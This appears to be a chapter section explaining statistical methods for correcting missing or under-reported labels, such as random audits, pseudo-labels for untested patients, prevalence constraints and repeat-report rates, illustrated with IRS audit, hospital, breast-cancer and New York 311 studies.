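*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used this sample to check whether the IRS was auditing the right people. In the most recent years studied, the agency audited the lowest earners as often as the highest. In the random audits, the chance of understated tax rose steadily with income. The sample covers some kinds of return more heavily than others, so researchers must weight each return to describe the whole population. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) notes that this makes it harder to use the sample to test methods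 of choosing audits.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used the same programme to study race. They estimated taxpayers' race from names and neighbourhoods because the IRS doesn't record it. For 2014, they found that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. Most of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for working families on low to moderate incomes.

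To find out why, they pooled 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014 and took the returns that claimed the credit. Because the IRS had checked all of these returns, the researchers could treat them as a small population with known answers. They then simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of claimants, the share the IRS actually audited.

| How the returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
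|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most understated tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most understated tax, as predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, as predicted by a model | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Selecting returns by predicted overclaimed credits produces nearly the actual gap, while selecting them by predicted total understated tax reverses it. Government documents describe the main audit programme for these claimants as a search for people who don't qualify for credits. The choice of what to predict therefore seems to explain much of the disparity, as it did when a hospital predicted spending instead of illness. Selecting returns by predicted total understated tax would also find more money, since those returns had understated tax by $10,164 on average, compared with $5,952 for returns selected by predicted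 overclaims.

The IRS keeps its selection method confidential, so the match with the simulated one is strong evidence but not proof. Even line-by-line audits miss some understated tax, but Elzayn and colleagues note that these errors are concentrated among the highest earners, who don't claim this credit. Their study still shows that random audits, unlike ordinary ones, can reveal what a different selection rule would have found on returns that ordinary audits skip.

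### Knowing who was tested

Hospital databases often record which patients had a test as well as who tested positive. The zero label is then correct for patients who tested negative, and only the untested patients' labels are in doubt. The simplest remedy is to train only on tested patients, but this discards much of the data and may work badly for the kinds of patients doctors rarely test.

In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens use all the patients. They first train a risk model on the tested patients. A second model estimates each patient's chance of being tested, t̂, based on the patient's features and group. Their method, a version of the standard expectation-maximization technique, then alternates between two steps.

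In the expectation step, tested patients keep their results, and each untested patient gets the model's current risk estimate as a provisional label, such as 0.4 instead of 0 or 1. In the maximization step, the risk model is refitted to make this penalty as small as possible on average:

L(Q, f) + Q × L(s, f × t̂)

Here Q is the label from the expectation step, f is the new risk estimate, s is the recorded label and L is log loss. The first term keeps f close to Q. The second compares s with f × t̂, the patient's chance of being both ill and tested. For an untested patient s is 0, so this term lowers f, and lowers it more when a test was likely. With Q at 0.4, the best f for an untested patient is about 0.38 if the chance of a test was 20%, and 0.31 if it was 80%.

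This counteracts the tendency of ordinary training on s to rank frequently tested patients too high. Chang and Wiens designed the method to improve rankings and evaluated only rankings, so a clinic shouldn't treat the method's scores as calibrated risks.

In one simulated setting, a quarter of people were tested, and the group with half as much illness was twice as likely to be tested. Counting untested people as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.657 across several rules for who was ill. The new method raised it to 0.787, and training on tested people alone raised it to 0.815. But the tested-only model was less dependable, with a worst AUC of 0.623, compared with 0.768 for the new method. It also had a larger worst-case gap between the groups' ROC curves, 0.083 compared with 0.060. This gap is zero if the model finds the same share of cases in both groups at every false positive rate. No method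 closed the gap well when very few people were tested, and the tested-only model was good enough when most were.

Chang and Wiens also tried to predict sepsis in 5,301 hospital patients. About 90% had received the relevant blood test, so the researchers treated the recorded outcomes as true and hid some according to invented testing rules. Their method had a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the labels. Three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between Black and White patients, although one of those three ranked patients worse than random guessing. The results on real features are encouraging, but the pattern of missing tests was artificial.

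The method provides no information about people who have no chance of being tested. If t̂ is 0, the second term is 0 whatever the risk, and the provisional label remains a guess based on other kinds of patient. The method also assumes that the recorded features explain both illness and testing. If doctors order tests because patients look pale, and the database doesn't include paleness, the tested patients will be sicker than untested patients with the same recorded features.

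### Weighting the cases that were recorded

Many datasets contain positive labels but no log of who was tested. If the builder knows how likely each kind of case is to be recorded, they can weight the recorded cases to account for the missing ones. A case with a 25% chance of being recorded counts as four, and one with a 50% chance counts as two.

In *PUe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) build on a method by Bekker, Robberechts and Davis to apply this idea to neural networks. They scale the weights to add up to 1 and combine them with existing methods for positive-unlabelled learning. The builder must also supply the overall share of true positives.

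The chance that a case is recorded, c, is hard to estimate. PUe trains a network to tell recorded positives from unlabelled rows, but this network learns the true risk times c, not c itself. The difference hardly matters for photographs, because a picture of a lorry certainly shows a vehicle, so the true risk is 1 and the two quantities are equal. It does matter for health records. In the previous section's example, group B's recorded risk was 6% with the symptom and 1% without it. Weights based on those figures would make a case without the symptom count six times as much as a case with it, even if both had the same chance of being recorded.

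Wang and colleagues tested PUe mainly on images with deliberately uneven labels. In one dataset, one of four vehicle types made up 72% of the labelled vehicles. PUe usually improved on the original methods by about 1% to 5%. On brain images from an Alzheimer's study, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, but most of these gains were no larger than the variation between runs.

Weighting works worst for the kinds of cases that are most often missed. If a kind of case has a 5% chance of being recorded and the builder estimates 1%, each recorded case counts as 100 cases instead of 20, so a few people can dominate training. Wang and colleagues found that PUe's advantage shrank when some types of positive had hardly any labels.

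### A known total

Public-health agencies often publish how common a disease is, even when nobody knows which individuals have it. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) used such a figure to predict breast cancer among 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank. About 51% of the women had a mammogram within ten years, and about 3% of those received a diagnosis.

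The data alone are consistent with any cancer rate among the untested women, from 0% to 100%. But published statistics suggested that about 2% of all the women had cancer. 51% of the women were tested, and 3% of those had cancer, which accounts for about 1.5 percentage points of the 2%. The remaining half a point must come from the untested women, so about 1% of them had cancer, a third of the rate among the tested women.

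To estimate individual risks, Balachandar and colleagues fitted a model in which each woman has a risk score r:

r = effects of her recorded features + z

log-odds of cancer = r

log-odds of a test = α × r + other effects of her features

Here z stands for things a doctor might notice but the data omit, such as pain. The "other effects" are reasons for testing besides risk, such as better access to a clinic.

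The known total serves as a prevalence constraint. A second constraint, the expertise constraint, assumes that some features affect testing only through risk. For example, a previous biopsy may make a mammogram more likely, but only because it indicates a higher risk. The model can use such features to estimate how strongly testing depends on risk, and then estimate whether other features, such as race, make testing more or less likely than risk alone would. In simulations, each constraint generally made the estimates more accurate.

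The known total also made the model's estimated age trend more plausible. Without it, the model estimated that cancer risk rose and then fell with age, contrary to other research. British women receive routine invitations for screening only from age 50, so younger women who have a mammogram tend to be at unusually high risk.

Among the tested women, those in the highest fifth of predicted risk had cancer 3.3 times as often as those in the lowest fifth. Among untested women who came to a later visit, the ratio was 2.5. This is good evidence that the predictions extend beyond the tested women, though women who return for a visit may not be typical of the untested. The estimates also suggested that Black and Asian women got fewer tests than their risk warranted, but the intervals were also consistent with no difference.

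A total for the whole population is less useful for comparing groups. In the previous section's example, a builder who learned that 7% of all 20,000 people were ill would know that 600 cases were missing, but they could all be missing from A or all from B. To divide them between the groups, the builder needs a total for each group or an assumption like the expertise constraint. That assumption can fail, since a woman who has had a biopsy already knows a clinic and may find it easier to get a mammogram. Published totals may also leave out undiagnosed cancers.

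### Repeat reports of the same problem

When a tree falls in the street, several people may report it. The first report shows that the problem exists, and how quickly others follow shows how readily people there report. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used these duplicate reports to separate the reporting rate from the number of problems without any outside count.

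They assume that reports about a problem arrive independently at an average rate of λ per day, which makes the average delay before the first report 1/λ days. For each problem, they count the further reports from the first one until the city inspects or repairs it, or for a set maximum time. Then

estimated λ = further reports / days observed after the first report

Suppose each of two neighbourhoods has 100 reported trees, and the city observes each tree for ten days after its first report. It receives 200 further reports about the trees in the first neighbourhood and 50 about those in the second. The reporting rates, λ, are therefore 0.2 and 0.05 per tree per day, and the average delays before a first report are 5 and 20 days. If every fallen tree lies in the street for ten days, the chance that it is reported at least once is 1 − e^(−10λ), or 86% in the first neighbourhood and 39% in the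 second. The 100 recorded trees would then represent about 116 fallen trees in the first neighbourhood and 254 in the second.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. The table gives their estimates of the average delay before the first report.

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, high risk | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
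| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Residents reported urgent problems sooner, but for every kind of problem, reports came about half as fast in Queens as in Manhattan. Reports also came faster in tracts with higher incomes, more graduates and more White residents. The delays in days are less certain than the ratios because the model treats about two-thirds of problems as ones that draw no further reports, and the published delays don't allow for this.

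In Chicago, Liu and colleagues analysed more than 900,000 reports to the transport and water departments. Open fire hydrants drew reports fastest. Reports came more slowly from areas with more Black residents, as in New York, but some other social patterns differed between the cities.

The estimates can help New York's parks department, which is considering giving priority to tree problems that have probably gone unreported for longest. For the most dangerous problems, the median time from start to repair was no more than 2 days in Manhattan but 14 days in Queens.

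The method needs public problems, independent reports and a city that logs duplicates. It doesn't suit bed bugs in a flat, because the few people who know about them probably talk to one another. It can also overestimate the reporting rate when problems of the same kind differ in visibility. If 100 trees on busy streets each draw 0.2 reports a day and 100 on quiet streets each draw 0.02, residents would report about 86 of the busy-street trees and 18 of the others over ten days. Because the reported trees are mostly the visible ones, the formula would give a reporting rate of 82%, when the true rate is 52%. Capture-recapture has the same weakness when some cases are easier to find than others.

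### Floods and broken heating

A city may have to act before repeat reports arrive. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model To Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, used the fact that floods affect neighbouring areas together. If every area around a silent one reports a flood, the silent area probably flooded too. In their model,

chance of a flood = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(θ₀ + θ₁ × (flooded neighbours − dry neighbours))))

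They estimated θ₁ at 0.15 for New York after Hurricane Ida. With θ₀ set to 0 for simplicity, an area with six flooded neighbours has an 86% chance of flooding. If no one there reports a flood, that chance falls to 55% if residents would report a flood 80% of the time, but only to 83% if they would report it 20% of the time.

Agostini and colleagues let the reporting rate vary with income, education, race and other features of each area. They trained the model on roughly the first four hours of reports and used it to predict which areas would report later. The model's AUC was 0.680, compared with 0.647 for a simple count of neighbours' reports. A version with one reporting rate for the whole city did just as well, at 0.682. Using neighbours evidently helped, but the test gives little support for the estimated differences in reporting.

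By those estimates, the reporting rate for White residents is 24% higher than the rate for Black residents and 18% higher than the rate for Hispanic residents. The model assumes that race and income can affect reporting but do not directly affect flooding, so a real difference in flooding could appear in the estimates as a reporting gap.

Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, studied a more private problem, using 1.6 million complaints about heating and hot water in New York. They note that random inspections or sensors would give better data but would be expensive. Their first model uses a building's age and structure to predict whether its heating fails, and the neighbourhood's population to predict whether a household calls the city. If each of u households calls with probability p, then

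chance of at least one call = 1 − (1 − p)^u

Their fitted value of p for an average neighbourhood is about 8%. The chance that anyone calls is then about 15% in a building with two homes and 98% in one with fifty, so small buildings can look trouble-free when they aren't.

The second analysis covers only buildings with at least one call, and compares each building's calls per home per day with those of similar buildings. Both methods linked lower reporting to areas with more elderly people, more children and more speakers of Asian languages with limited English. In one small area of Staten Island, there were 12 calls in eight winters from three buildings for elderly people with a total of 265 homes.

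Neighbourhoods with more Black residents appeared to report heating problems more often, the opposite of the pattern for trees and floods. Boxer and colleagues caution that these residents tend to live in larger buildings with more frequent and perhaps more serious problems. They also suspect that some expensive areas appear to report less because landlords there fix the heating quickly. The second analysis has another weakness, because it times each problem from the first call. If residents wait a week before calling, the problem looks a week shorter and their calls look more frequent.

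### Flags, ratings and health records

An AI developer could use several of these methods, but few of them suit every kind of label.

| Method | User flags | Chatbot ratings | Health records | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Yes | Yes, by asking random users | Yes, if a test can still detect the illness | Reviewers, surveys or tests |
| Knowing who was tested | If the platform logs reviews | Doubtful | If the data include negative tests | Mostly engineering |
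| Known total | Only after sampling posts | Only after a survey | Often, but less often by group | Low if the total exists |
| Repeat reports | Yes | No | Rarely | Storing every flag and view |
| Neighbouring areas | Unclear | No | Perhaps for infectious diseases | Modelling, and data on location |

Auditing flags takes a lot of reviewers' time. If 0.1% of unflagged posts break the rules, reviewers have to read about 40,000 posts to find 40 that do. At 100 posts an hour, that is 400 hours for each language. Using a language model would reduce this time, but it may make the most mistakes in the languages where users' reports are least complete.

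Using repeat flags takes less work. The developer can replace days with views and count how many further flags a post gets per thousand views after its first flag. This requires keeping duplicate flags and the time of each view, and it works only while the post stays visible. An organised campaign would make the estimate unreliable, because its members don't flag independently, but a small audit could reveal the problem. If the estimate from repeat flags is that users catch 86% of violations in a community, but reviewers find as many violations among its unflagged posts as users had flagged, the estimate is too high.

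Ratings are easier to audit because satisfaction is common. If 400 randomly chosen users in a group answer a survey and 70% are satisfied, the margin of error is under five percentage points. Getting people to answer is difficult, so the developer may have to pay them. Chang and Wiens's method is a poor substitute because it assumes that once the features are known, whether someone gives a rating doesn't depend on the outcome, but angry users may rate because they are angry. Repeat reports don't help either, since usually only one person sees each answer.

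With health records, the developer should first ask for the negative test results, which hospitals often already have. An audit can cost far more. At $50 a test, checking 1,000 people in each of two groups would cost $100,000, and getting the same precision for a disease 100 times rarer would cost $10 million. Some illnesses can't be audited afterwards. A blood test today won't show whether a patient had sepsis three years ago, so the developer would have to test new patients and wait for the results.
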